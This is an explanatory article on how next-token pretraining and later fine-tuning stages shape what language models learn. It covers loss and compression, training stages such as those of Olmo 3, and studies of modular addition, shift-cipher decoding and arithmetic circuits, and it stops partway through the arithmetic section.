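# How next-token pretraining and fine-tuning shape what language models learn

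## How a language model is trained, and how that differs from writing a program

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes, for every item in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that this item comes next. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their replies by running such a network repeatedly, adding one item to the text each time. The network is a long chain of multiplications and additions whose output depends on its weights, which are usually billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train the network by starting with random weights, running it on an enormous amount of text, and using an automatic procedure to adjust the weights so that the network assigns this text a higher probability. This first stage, called pretraining, produces the base model. Post-training then uses smaller and more selective material to turn the base model into an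 assistant.

Programmers write the code that runs the network and the code that adjusts its weights, but nobody writes instructions for translating a sentence or adding two numbers. How the network handles a given text depends on the weights, which are set by training. Which rules training produces is an empirical question, and the place to start is the quantity that training minimises.

The idea of studying language by guessing it goes back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who around 1950 had people guess English text letter by letter. *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) recounts a trial in which the guesser got 89 of 129 letters right, and reports that Shannon's experiments gave an estimate of about 1 bit of information per letter. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) point out that developers now train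 language models essentially to succeed at this guessing game. OpenAI pretrained GPT-1 (2018) to predict the next token in books, then fine-tuned it on particular tasks, and later models kept that order on a far larger scale.

### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

The vocabulary consists of tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and spaces. OLMo 2 1B, a small open model in the study by Scheibner and colleagues, has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, which average about 4.8 characters each in web text.

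The correct answer for each prediction is the next token in the text, so nobody has to label the data. In a passage of five tokens, the network predicts the second token from the first, the third from the first two, and so on, making four predictions in all. A mask inside the network hides later tokens from each position, so the network can make all four predictions in one pass.

For each position the network computes a raw score z for every token v in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

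p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Training then compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next. The pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token:

L = −E[log p(next token | preceding tokens)]

E stands for the average over positions in the corpus. Developers plot this number over the course of training as a loss curve.

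Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the", the vocabulary has only three tokens, and the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.5, "floor" 0.3 and "roof" 0.2. The text continues with "mat", so the loss at this position is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If training raises the probability of "mat" to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.22. If the model had given "mat" only 0.01, the loss would have been 4.6, because the loss heavily penalizes giving the actual next token a very low probability.

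The gradient, the list of derivatives of the loss, determines the direction of the change. With softmax, the derivative with respect to a token's score is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the true token and 0 for all others. In the example this gives −0.5 for "mat", 0.3 for "floor" and 0.2 for "roof". Training moves against the gradient, so the score of "mat" goes up and the other two go down, in those proportions. If one could change the scores directly, subtracting 1.83 times the gradient would bring the probabilities to 0.80, 0.11 and 0.09.

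The scores are outputs, however, and only the weights are adjustable. In the last layer the score of a token is the product z_v = w_v · h, where h is a vector that the earlier layers have computed from the context and w_v is a vector of weights belonging to token v. One step of training changes the latter as follows:

w_v ← w_v − η (p_v − y_v) h

Here y_v is the target and η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step. The vector for "mat" moves towards h, and those for "floor" and "roof" move away from it. Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus to carry the same error back through the earlier layers and compute a correction for every weight in the network.

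In practice, training averages the corrections from many positions before each update to the weights. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a model trained on 2,097,152 tokens per step for 100,000 steps, or about 210 billion tokens in all. The corpus held 2.28 trillion tokens, so the run covered about 9 percent of it and repeated nothing. Each weight affects predictions for many texts, so training on one text can improve or worsen the predictions for another.

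### What a perfect predictor would do

Write D for the distribution of texts and M for the probabilities that the model gives them. The expected loss over whole texts is the cross-entropy H(D, M) = −Σ D(x) log M(x). Adding and subtracting log D(x) inside the sum splits it into two parts:

H(D, M) = H(D) + KL(D ‖ M)

The first part, H(D) = −Σ D(x) log D(x), is the entropy of the text, which measures its unpredictability and doesn't depend on the model's weights. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ D(x) log [D(x)/M(x)], measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match. A model that minimises the loss perfectly therefore gives each continuation the same probability it has in the source.

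If a phrase continues with A, the correct answer, in 70 percent of cases and with B, a common mistake, in 30 percent, the entropy is 0.61. A model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and the difference of 0.08 is the divergence. A model that gives A 0.9 and B 0.1 favours the correct answer more strongly, but its loss is higher, at 0.76. The formula has no term for truth, so the best predictor still gives B 0.3 unless the earlier text makes the mistake less likely, for example because it is written in the style of an encyclopedia.

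In real corpora, however, most contexts longer than a few dozen tokens occur only once, so the observed continuation follows its context 100% of the time, and a model that matched these frequencies would have memorised the corpus. To predict new text, the model has to estimate probabilities from other contexts that resemble the current one. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how training can encode this resemblance in the weights. In the idealised case of unlimited data, and under some regularity conditions, accurate prediction places tokens that occur in similar contexts close together in the network's vector space. Wang also ran a small simulation with 16 hidden groups of tokens. The distances between the groups' vectors correlated at 0.79 with the differences between their contexts, although the training data never labelled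 the groups.

The entropy of English, which is the lowest average loss any model could reach, is still unknown because a model's loss only gives an upper bound on it. Scheibner and colleagues measured how the loss falls as models see more preceding text. On web pages it was still falling at about 10,000 characters, but on poems it seemed to level off. They also tracked their own model during training and found that its predictions from short contexts came close to their final quality early on, while those from long contexts improved much more slowly.

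### Prediction as compression

Any next-token predictor can be used to compress files through a method called arithmetic coding. The sender and receiver have the same model. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual first token, divides that part among the possible second tokens, and continues to the end of the file. It then sends a number inside the final interval. If a file has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, the final interval has a length of one sixteenth, and specifying a number inside it takes about four bits, plus a small overhead. The receiver uses the model to divide the interval in the same way, finds which part contains the number, recovers the first token, and repeats the process with that token as context.

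Encoding a token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is the token's loss measured in bits. Raising the true token's probability from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces this from 1 bit to 0.32. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) stress in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that minimising the pretraining loss is the same task as minimising the size of the compressed file. They used Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model trained mainly on text, to compress greyscale image patches to 43.4 percent of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4 percent. PNG, a specialised image format, compressed the patches to 58.5 percent, and FLAC, a specialised audio format, compressed the speech to 30.3 percent.

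Those rates leave out the model, which the receiver also needs. Llama 2 7B compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9 percent of its size, but the compressed text and the model's weights together were about 14 times as large as the original. A model that large may also have memorised some of Wikipedia. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) offers a cleaner test, in which Qwen3 models compressed news articles from 2026, about a year newer than the models. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, needed 0.80 bits per byte, compared with 3.03 for the program gzip, and the 14-billion-weight model needed 0.60. The models could not have memorised these articles, so they compressed them using regularities they had learned about English and the world that news describes.

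Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) prove in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* that efficient next-token prediction is equivalent to efficient compression that preserves alphabetical order. A predictor can be turned into such a compressor with at most 2 extra bits for the whole text, and the compressor can be turned into a predictor with no extra loss. An efficient compressor that doesn't preserve order can't always be turned into an efficient predictor if, as most cryptographers believe, there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

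Predicting a text in reading order can be harder than describing the whole text. Suppose a file holds a scrambled string followed by the original. A compressor can store only the original and redo the scrambling when it decompresses the file. A next-token predictor processes the scrambled string first, so it would have to reverse the scrambling to predict the rest.

### From predicting text to producing replies

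Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token loss but changes the data. Developers continue training on example conversations and average the loss over only the tokens of the reply. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil-language model, explains that the model should learn to write replies and doesn't need to predict what users say. Language models can also write the examples. For Agaram, other language models wrote most of the replies in the generated part of the data.

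Preference-based training replaces the single correct reply with a comparison. In the version that OpenAI's InstructGPT made standard, people choose the better of several replies, developers train a separate reward model to predict such choices, and reinforcement learning then makes highly scored replies more likely. A widespread shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), works on the pairs without a reward model. For a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻ to the same prompt, it minimises

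−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ a frozen copy of it from before this stage, β a constant and σ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one.

The contrast between better and worse replies itself carries information, as Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) show in *Olmo 3*, which documents a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Further fine-tuning on replies from Qwen3 32B made their already fine-tuned model worse. But the model improved when they paired replies from Qwen3 32B with much poorer ones from Qwen3 0.6B and trained it on the difference.

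Reinforcement learning on checkable answers needs neither example replies nor human choices. In the Olmo 3 recipe, the model writes eight replies to each prompt, and a program checks them by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running code against tests. Suppose two of the eight replies are correct and score 1, while the others score 0. Each reply's advantage is its score minus the mean of 0.25, so the correct replies have an advantage of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Training then raises the probability of every token in the correct replies and lowers it in the wrong ones, in proportion to the advantage. If all eight replies get the same score, every advantage is zero and the algorithm drops the group. About a fifth of the prompts were general chat, where replies can't be strictly checked, so another language model graded them.

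Reinforcement learning is mathematically close to pretraining. Leaving aside some technical corrections, each token in a sampled reply produces the same gradient as in pretraining, predicted probability minus target, multiplied by the advantage. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses one formulation for both fixed texts and texts that the model generates, so developers can mix them at any time without a separate algorithm for each stage. The optimum is different, however, because a perfect pretrained model reproduces the frequencies of a corpus, while a model trained to maximise a score does best by putting all its probability on the highest-scoring replies, whether or not they resemble any corpus.

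### Mid-training and the blurred boundary

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and post-training. *OctoThinker* (2025) repeats a report that the term first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines mid-training as a stage that uses more specialised data than pretraining, often including code, mathematics and instructions, while keeping some general text in the mixture.

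Olmo 3 shows the whole sequence, because its developers published the data and the intermediate models. These are the amounts for the version with 7 billion weights that writes out its reasoning before it answers:

| Stage | Material | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages (76%), academic PDFs (14%), code (7%), mathematics, encyclopedias | 5.93 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training | Selected web text, synthetic mathematics, code, questions and answers, instructions, written-out reasoning | 100 billion tokens |
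| Long-context extension | Long documents, mixed with other text | 50 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27 million prompts with reasoning and replies | 45.4 billion tokens |
| Preference training (DPO) | Pairs of a better and a worse reply | 150,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts with a checker or a grader | 104,869 prompts |

Ettinger and colleagues kept questions, answers and chats out of the first stage of training. In mid-training, instructions and written-out reasoning made up about 14 billion of the 100 billion tokens, and synthetic mathematics made up another 19 billion. The model's average on mathematical tests rose from 23.5 to 59.8 during this stage, before any post-training. The instruction and reasoning data account for only part of such gains. In a controlled comparison using an earlier mixture and the same total number of tokens, including these data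 raised the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7 and also raised scores in the other categories.

A base model may therefore have already seen billions of tokens of assistant-like text. When such a model follows an instruction or solves a problem step by step, we cannot conclude that predicting ordinary web pages was enough to produce this behavior. *Closing the Loop* goes further. It includes instruction-following data in the pretraining corpus itself, and its mid-training uses about 100 billion tokens of instructions with responses, applying the loss only to the responses. This is the same procedure as supervised fine-tuning, on a scale that used to be typical of pretraining.

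The order of stages has become fairly standard. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on another fully open model, lists the same six. The relative sizes of the stages vary a great deal. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the developers of SmolLM3, a small open model, used 8 trillion tokens for pretraining and 3.2 trillion, or 40 percent as many, for the stages between pretraining and post-training. For Olmo 3 7B the figure is 2.5 percent. The companies behind the strongest models publish much less about their data, so how they divide training among the stages is largely unknown.

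### A written rule and a learned one

A programmer who needs addition writes something like this:

```
def add(a, b):
    return a + b
```

This is an explicit program, so anyone can read the rule, see that it covers numbers nobody has tried, and correct it if it is wrong. A language model encounters addition as text, for instance "23 + 45 = 68". Training raises the probability of the token "68" after "23 + 45 =", and any change to the weights that achieves this lowers the loss. The computer running the model performs billions of additions for each token, by rules that engineers wrote, but those operations compute the network's scores, and none of them is the sum of 23 and 45. If the network gives the right sum, it does so because of what its weights encode after training.

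The training examples don't determine which rule the network learns. Suppose that every sum in the training data has a result below 100. The rule "add the numbers" fits all of them. So do "add the numbers and keep only the last two digits" and a table that lists the sums in the data and returns 7 for everything else. For 70 + 50, these rules give 120, 20 and 7. All three have the same loss, because the loss depends only on the training examples. More varied data rules out some candidates, but infinitely many functions fit any finite set of examples and differ elsewhere. Which one the network learns depends on its architecture, its initial weights, the order of the data, the optimisation procedure, and everything else that the same weights have to predict.

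Even the probabilities a model assigns for every possible input would not fully determine its inner workings. Wang notes that prediction fixes the internal vectors only up to an equivalence class, so different sets of vectors can give the same predictions. In the simplest case, applying the same rotation to the context vector h and all token vectors w_v does not change any product w_v · h, so the predictions stay the same.

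Small networks trained on clock arithmetic, where 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour dial, are a more substantial case. Earlier work had found networks that use a "Clock" method, representing each number as an angle and adding the angles. For 8 + 6, 240° plus 180° is 420°, the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) shows that very similar networks often use a "Pizza" method instead. They average the two positions on the dial, which gives a point in the direction of 210°, and then double that angle, which again leads to 60°. Changing a network's width or the strength of its attention mechanism can switch it from the Clock method to the Pizza method, and many networks run several imperfect copies of the Pizza method side by side.

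*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out the formulas. With k for the frequency, the factor that converts a number into an angle, and c for a candidate answer, the scores are

Clock: cos(k(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c))

Both formulas give their highest value when c is the correct sum. In the Pizza formula, the first factor shrinks as the two numbers move apart on the dial. When they are opposite each other, such as 8 and 2, their average lies at the centre and the signal is zero, so the network must use other frequencies for them. The two kinds of network can give the same answers with different degrees of confidence.

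Researchers disagree about how deep the difference goes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds the same abstract procedure in both kinds of network, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which determines a number by combining partial information about it. Two networks can therefore share an algorithm at one level of description and differ at a more detailed one, so a claim that a model "uses" an algorithm is incomplete without the level of description.

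### Memorised pairs, heuristics and algorithms

Memorised pairs cover only inputs that occurred in training, or near copies of them. Heuristics cover more inputs, but each may give only part of the answer or an estimate. For example, one heuristic infers the last digit of a sum from the last digits of the two numbers, which always gives that digit correctly but doesn't determine the others. Another estimates the size of the result and is slightly off on many inputs. Several heuristics together can determine the correct answer over a wide range of inputs. A general algorithm, such as adding digit by digit with a carry, gives the correct answer for every input of the kind it handles, as long as there is enough room for the steps. A trained network may contain all of these at once, for different inputs or even for the same one.

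Behavioural tests compare outputs with correct answers, and how much they reveal depends on the inputs chosen. If a model fails on sums with more digits than it saw in training, it lacks a fully general method, or at least doesn't apply one to those sums. Success on familiar inputs doesn't show whether it has such a method, and test questions leaked into the training data make this problem worse. Ettinger and colleagues ran the last version of their mid-training with and without leaked benchmark questions. Removing them lowered the scores on several tests, including the reading-comprehension sets DROP and SQuAD, though the removal also took away legitimate practice examples. The grade-school mathematics test GSM8K had leaked completely, yet the model did better without the leaked copies, probably because their format differed from the test's. This suggests that a model's recall of a memorised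 question and answer can depend closely on their wording.

A low score can also be misleading. In another trial, the same team included the special markers of chat transcripts in mid-training, and the GSM8K score fell from 49 to 0. Most of the drop occurred because the model had begun to print the markers in its output and the scoring program could no longer find the answers, not because the model had become worse at arithmetic.

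A probe is a small classifier that tests what information a network's internal activations carry. Researchers record the activations while the model reads many inputs, then train the classifier to recover some property from them, such as the tens digit of a sum. If this works on new inputs, the activations carry that information in a form that is easy to extract, but the network may not use it. For example, a probe that recovers the position of each number on the dial should succeed on both Clock and Pizza networks, so it would not show which method the network goes on to use. The classifier needs to be simple, because a powerful one could work out the property itself from raw traces of the input.

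Researchers can intervene on a model's activations to test whether they affect its output. For example, a researcher can run a model on "23 + 45" and replace some of its activations with those from a run on "23 + 47". If the answer changes from 68 to 70, the replaced activations carry information about the second number that the output depends on. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, but it applies only to the inputs and components the researcher tested. If the answer doesn't change, it may be only because another part of the network compensated for the change. Artificial changes can also put the network into states that no real text would produce.

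An account based on such experiments can also leave the workings of a component unexplained. *Modular addition without black-boxes* points out that the original evidence that Pizza networks double the angle came from feeding every possible input to the layer and recording its outputs, which shows what the layer does but not how. With 59 numbers on the dial, there are 3,481 pairs to try. A language model has too many possible inputs to try them all, so researchers have to choose which ones to test.

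## Why models decode ciphers better when the answer is likely text

A shift cipher replaces each letter of a message with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". Decoding moves each letter back by the same number of places, wrapping from A to Z when necessary. Each message has exactly one correct decoding, and the same rule works for all 25 shifts and for any message, whether or not it makes sense.

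In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that some of these messages would nevertheless be much harder for language models than others. Autoregression is another name for next-token prediction. They argued that a system shaped by predicting internet text should do better on tasks that appear often in such text than on equally simple tasks that rarely do. It should also do better when the correct answer is likely text, even if the task is deterministic, meaning that the input alone fixes the answer. They expected the probability of the input to matter too, but less. These predictions are about relative performance, so they don't imply that models can't solve the harder cases.

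### The eleven tasks

The team tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on shift ciphers, a keyboard-based cipher, and Pig Latin. The other tasks were reversing a list of words, swapping articles with the word before them, forming acronyms, counting, sorting, multiplying, computing linear functions, and giving the birthdays of public figures. In most experiments, the models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

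The researchers varied the probability of the answer by using three sets of sentences. The first was 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For the second, they used another language model to replace some words with unlikely ones ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"). They then shuffled the words to get the third, even less likely set. GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9 percent of 1,000 words that its vocabulary stores as single tokens, so poor spelling does not explain the models' difficulty with ciphers.

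These are some of GPT-4's results from 2023, as percentages of correct answers:

| What varied | Task | Likely or common case | Unlikely or rare case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Decoding a shift of 13 | 51 | 13 |
| Answer | Reversing a list of words | 97 | 53 |
| Answer | Translating Pig Latin into English | 83 | 28 |
| Answer | Swapping articles | 83 | 2 |
| Task | Pig Latin with a common or a rare ending | 42 | 23 |
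| Task | Computing 9/5x + 32 or 7/5x + 31 | 33 | 0 |
| Task | Sorting words alphabetically or in reverse | 80 | 32 |

The variants of Pig Latin differ only in the syllable they add to words that begin with a vowel, so "and" becomes "andway" in one and "andhay" in another. The formula 9/5x + 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, while 7/5x + 31 has no particular use. The two formulas give different results for the same x, so the researchers also ran a version with matching answers, in which GPT-4 scored 44 percent on the first formula and 0 percent on the second.

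Shift ciphers show the influence of task frequency most clearly. A shift of 13, which people use on internet forums to hide puzzle solutions and spoilers, is over 100 times as common in web text as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but from a shift of 12 it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It scored 82 percent at a shift of 1, a common textbook example, and 76 percent at a shift of 3, which Julius Caesar used, but only 2 percent at a shift of 2. If GPT-4 had applied a general rule, a shift of 2 should have been about as easy as 1 or 3.

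GPT-4 scored 82 percent when sorting numbers in ascending order and 80 percent in descending order, which web text mentions about equally often. The researchers ran this test to check whether reverse order is harder than alphabetical order regardless of frequency. The results for the two formulas are harder to interpret. GPT-4 did better on 9/5x + 32 when the prompt mentioned Celsius and Fahrenheit, as one would expect if it had learned the formula from temperatures, but it also improved when the prompt opened with a sentence that added no information.

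Input probability had a weaker effect, as predicted. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly encoded 21 percent of likely sentences and 11 percent of unlikely ones. The effect was large only in the birthday task, where the model has no rule to apply and must have learned each date. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 to the comparison. Claude 3 also decoded some of the rare shifts well, which suggests a more general method, but its accuracy was still highest at a shift of 13.

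### How a strong expectation overturns a correct decoding

Bayes' rule explains why the probability of the answer can matter in a task that leaves nothing to chance:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right, the likelihood, measures how well a candidate answer fits the encoded text. The second, the prior, is how probable that answer is as a piece of text, regardless of the input. If the likelihood is 1 for the correct decoding and 0 for every other, the prior can't change the result. But a trained network's estimates are rarely that exact, and when several candidates have a likelihood above zero, the prior helps decide between them.

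Suppose a message encoded with a shift of 13 ends in "znc", and the model has already decoded the rest as "The cat slept on the". The last word is "map". "Mat" would have been "zng", which differs by one letter. Let the two words have these invented values:

| Candidate | Likelihood | Prior | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| map | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| mat | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.006 |

The encoded letters favour "map" by 45 to 1, but the prior favours "mat" by 300 to 1. If these are the only candidates, "mat" has a probability of 87 percent, so the model gives the wrong answer. The model would choose "map" only if the likelihood of "mat" fell below 0.003. If the message had ended in "mat", a model with the same imprecision would almost certainly have decoded it correctly.

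A program for decoding lower-case letters has no such weakness:

```
def decode(text, shift):
    return "".join(chr((ord(c) - 97 - shift) % 26 + 97) for c in text)
```

A program that decodes a shift cipher converts each letter to a number, subtracts the shift and converts the result back. The code doesn't refer to English words or their frequency, so a prior toward likely text doesn't affect the program's output. The program decodes "znc" to "map" with a shift of 13, and it works equally well with a shift of 12.

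GPT-4's errors fit the Bayesian account. McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each of their likely sentences to make it odd but still grammatical, as in one ending with "a bridge of their owl". GPT-4 decoded this as "a bridge of their own", and across the set it produced the original sentence more often than the altered one, which was the correct answer. With rare shifts, the likelihood should be so imprecise that the prior almost completely determines the output. In one case with a shift of 10, GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a university professor as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

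The account describes the problem the network has to solve, and the researchers don't claim that the network computes a likelihood and a prior separately. The training objective doesn't reward such errors either. If every encoded message in the corpus came with its correct decoding, a perfect predictor would make no decoding errors. The bias comes from predicting text imperfectly, and McCoy and colleagues note that other ways of modelling text would probably produce it too.

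### How closely models follow the frequencies in their corpus

OpenAI does not publish GPT-4's training data, so the researchers had to estimate frequencies from public collections of web text. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, could make a direct comparison by using Pythia, a family of base models with 70 million to 12 billion weights and a public training corpus. For any context in the corpus, the empirical next-token distribution is

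P(token | context) = count(context followed by token) / count(context)

A model that perfectly minimised the pretraining loss would reproduce these frequencies. Izzo measured how far the models were from them using total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For 20 percent of the sampled contexts, the distance was at most 0.0056. Many of these contexts were fragments of code or templates that occur thousands or millions of times and nearly always continue in the same way.

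Many other contexts showed large differences, for two main reasons. Some contexts are rare. The phrase "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occurs once in the corpus, so its empirical distribution puts 100 percent on one continuation. The 12-billion-parameter model spread its probability over many continuations, as a useful predictor should. More surprisingly, the models also did poorly on some contexts that occur over 10,000 times and have many different continuations. Among these frequent contexts, the distance between the model's distribution and the empirical one tended to be larger when the next token was less predictable (rank correlation 0.81). In several of the worst cases, the model's probabilities were more spread out than the real frequencies.

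Base models can therefore follow corpus frequencies very closely where a context is common and its continuation nearly fixed, but they smooth over the frequencies elsewhere. Such smoothing would leave some probability on wrong decodings, as the Bayesian argument requires, but Izzo did not test ciphers. A newly encoded sentence doesn't occur in the corpus, so there is no empirical distribution to compare the model's predictions with. The 20 percent figure also depends on the sample, which deliberately included far more short and frequent contexts than a random sample would.

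### What changes when the model writes out its steps

In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 decode seven-letter words one letter at a time before giving the whole word. They used all 25 shifts and sorted the words into five groups, from common words to nonsense strings. With this method, GPT-4's accuracy rose from zero at most shifts to an average of 32 percent. GPT-4 was almost perfect when the same task was presented as arithmetic on sequences of numbers, so it was able to perform the underlying operation.

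Accuracy was much higher when the answer was a likely word than when it was an unlikely one. It also fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25, as if each letter were decoded in several small steps with a chance of error at each. Moving a letter forward one place is the same as moving it back 25, so a shift of n needs at most min(n, 26 − n) steps. A shift of 13 needs the most steps by this count, yet accuracy jumped there, which suggests memorisation of this popular cipher.

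The researchers also compared the letters GPT-4 wrote down with its final answers. For each row below, GPT-4 decoded 100 words:

| Shift | Words | All letters correct in the steps | Final word correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Likely | 26 | 53 |
| 4 | Unlikely | 21 | 8 |
| 13 | Likely | 16 | 70 |
| 13 | Unlikely | 16 | 26 |

At a shift of 13, GPT-4 wrote down the right letters equally often for likely and unlikely words. The 44-percentage-point difference in accuracy arose entirely when it combined the letters into a final answer. If its steps gave S, T, A, Z, it might still answer "STAY". That would be an error if the word was "STAZ", but would correct a mistake if the word was "STAY". Of the 70 correct answers for likely words at this shift, 55 followed steps with at least one error, so a correct final word is weak evidence that the model decoded the letters correctly.

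GPT-4's accuracy still depended on writing out the letters. When Prabhakar and colleagues told it to work out each letter silently and write an asterisk in its place, accuracy dropped to about the level of answering directly. They concluded that GPT-4 combined memorisation with a noisy form of genuine reasoning.

### Reasoning models and later tests

OpenAI's o1 was one of the first models trained with reinforcement learning on long chains of thought. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the original tests on its preview version. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47 percent for the least likely answers to 92 percent for the most likely. But its accuracy no longer seemed to depend on how common the task was. It scored 100 percent on acronyms made from the first letter of each word and 99.9 percent on those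 made from the second letter, where GPT-4 had scored only 3 percent.

Scores this close to 100 can hide a difference in difficulty, so the team made two of the tasks harder. o1 was clearly better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order when all the words in a list began with "i". It also decoded a shift of 13 better than one of 12 when the answers were less likely. OpenAI hid the chain of thought but reported its length. o1 used more tokens for unlikely answers on all four tasks in that part of the study. It also used far more for rare ciphers and acronyms than for common ones, but about the same number within the other three pairs of common and rare tasks. Reinforcement learning had thus reduced the effects of probability, but they were still measurable.

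Later cipher tests cover only parts of the question:

- Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, reused the seven-letter words with all 25 shifts. With a simple request to reason step by step, GPT-4o reached 80 percent and o3-mini, a later reasoning model from OpenAI, 94 to 98 percent. This leaves little room for an effect of task frequency in o3-mini, but the test contained only words from the most likely group.
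- *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that GPT-4o decoded at most 36 percent of natural texts exactly at a shift of 12. Four smaller open models decoded none.
- Li, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *CipherBank*, had models infer the cipher from three examples and then decode a new passage without a single wrong character. At a shift of 13, Claude 3.5 scored 83 percent, DeepSeek-R1 73 and o1 60. The task is different enough that one can't compare these scores with GPT-4's 51 percent.

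Of these tests, *CipherBank* comes closest to comparing likely with unlikely answers. Li and colleagues also added noise to some of its passages so that models could rely less on context. But the models they tested are much older than the strongest ones of late 2026. There seems to be no published comparison of this kind for the newer models, so it is unknown whether the effect persists in them. A model that can run code can avoid the problem by writing a program like the one above. McCoy and colleagues saw much better results in informal trials when GPT-4 did this.

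### Whether people are any different

People also do better on tasks they have practised than on similar new ones, and they read likely sentences more easily. McCoy and colleagues accept this, and in their 2023 paper they even suggest that people decoding the sentence about the owl might well write "own". But they argue that people are probably less sensitive to probability than models are, because people have to cope with a wider variety of tasks and can use working memory and explicit reasoning to apply one rule to every shift. They didn't test any people, so this is a conjecture.

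A fair comparison would also have to test people and GPT-4 under the same conditions. GPT-4 scored 2 percent at a shift of 2 when it had to answer at once, which is more like asking a person to decode a sentence at sight than giving them pencil and paper. If people made the same errors, the results would no longer show a difference between language models and humans. They would still show that GPT-4 was not decoding the way the program does, since the program's accuracy doesn't depend on the sentence.

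## How pretrained models add and subtract

The cipher experiments could only compare inputs with outputs, because OpenAI has not released GPT-4's weights. With open models, researchers can also examine the computation in between, and many have studied simple arithmetic this way. A typical prompt is "226 - 68 =". Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, represents each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it has to produce "158" in one pass through the network.

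Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that the model adds and subtracts by combining many partial rules, which they call a "bag of heuristics". In their account, it has neither memorised the answer nor learned something like the schoolbook method.

### Finding the neurons behind 226 − 68

Llama 3 is a transformer, the type of network used in most current language models. Its attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another, and its MLP layers process each position separately. An MLP layer consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the product to the network's running result.

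Nikankin and colleagues located the important components by activation patching. They ran the model on 226 − 68, replaced one component's activation at a time with its activation from another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how far the probabilities moved from 158 towards 38:

E = ½ [ (P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158) ]

P is the probability before the swap and P\* the probability after it. If a swap lowers the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03, the effect is 1.5.

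The team did this for Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and got similar results. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copied information about the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and the later MLP layers computed the answer there. A probe could reliably read the correct answer only at this position, and only from layer 16 onwards.

They then replaced the activations of all other components with averages over many arithmetic prompts. The remaining circuit kept 96 percent of the model's performance. This figure is the score of the correct answer relative to the highest score, not the share of problems solved, and the test included only problems that the full model gets right. In the later MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough. For each of the four basic operations, roughly 45 percent of the important neurons mattered only for that operation.

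### How partial rules add up to an answer

One neuron in layer 24 is strongly active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its output raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to the remainder when the result is divided by some number, or to a pattern in the result's digits. Some respond to a property of only one of the two input numbers, such as being even, and these often pass information to later layers without directly raising the answer's score.

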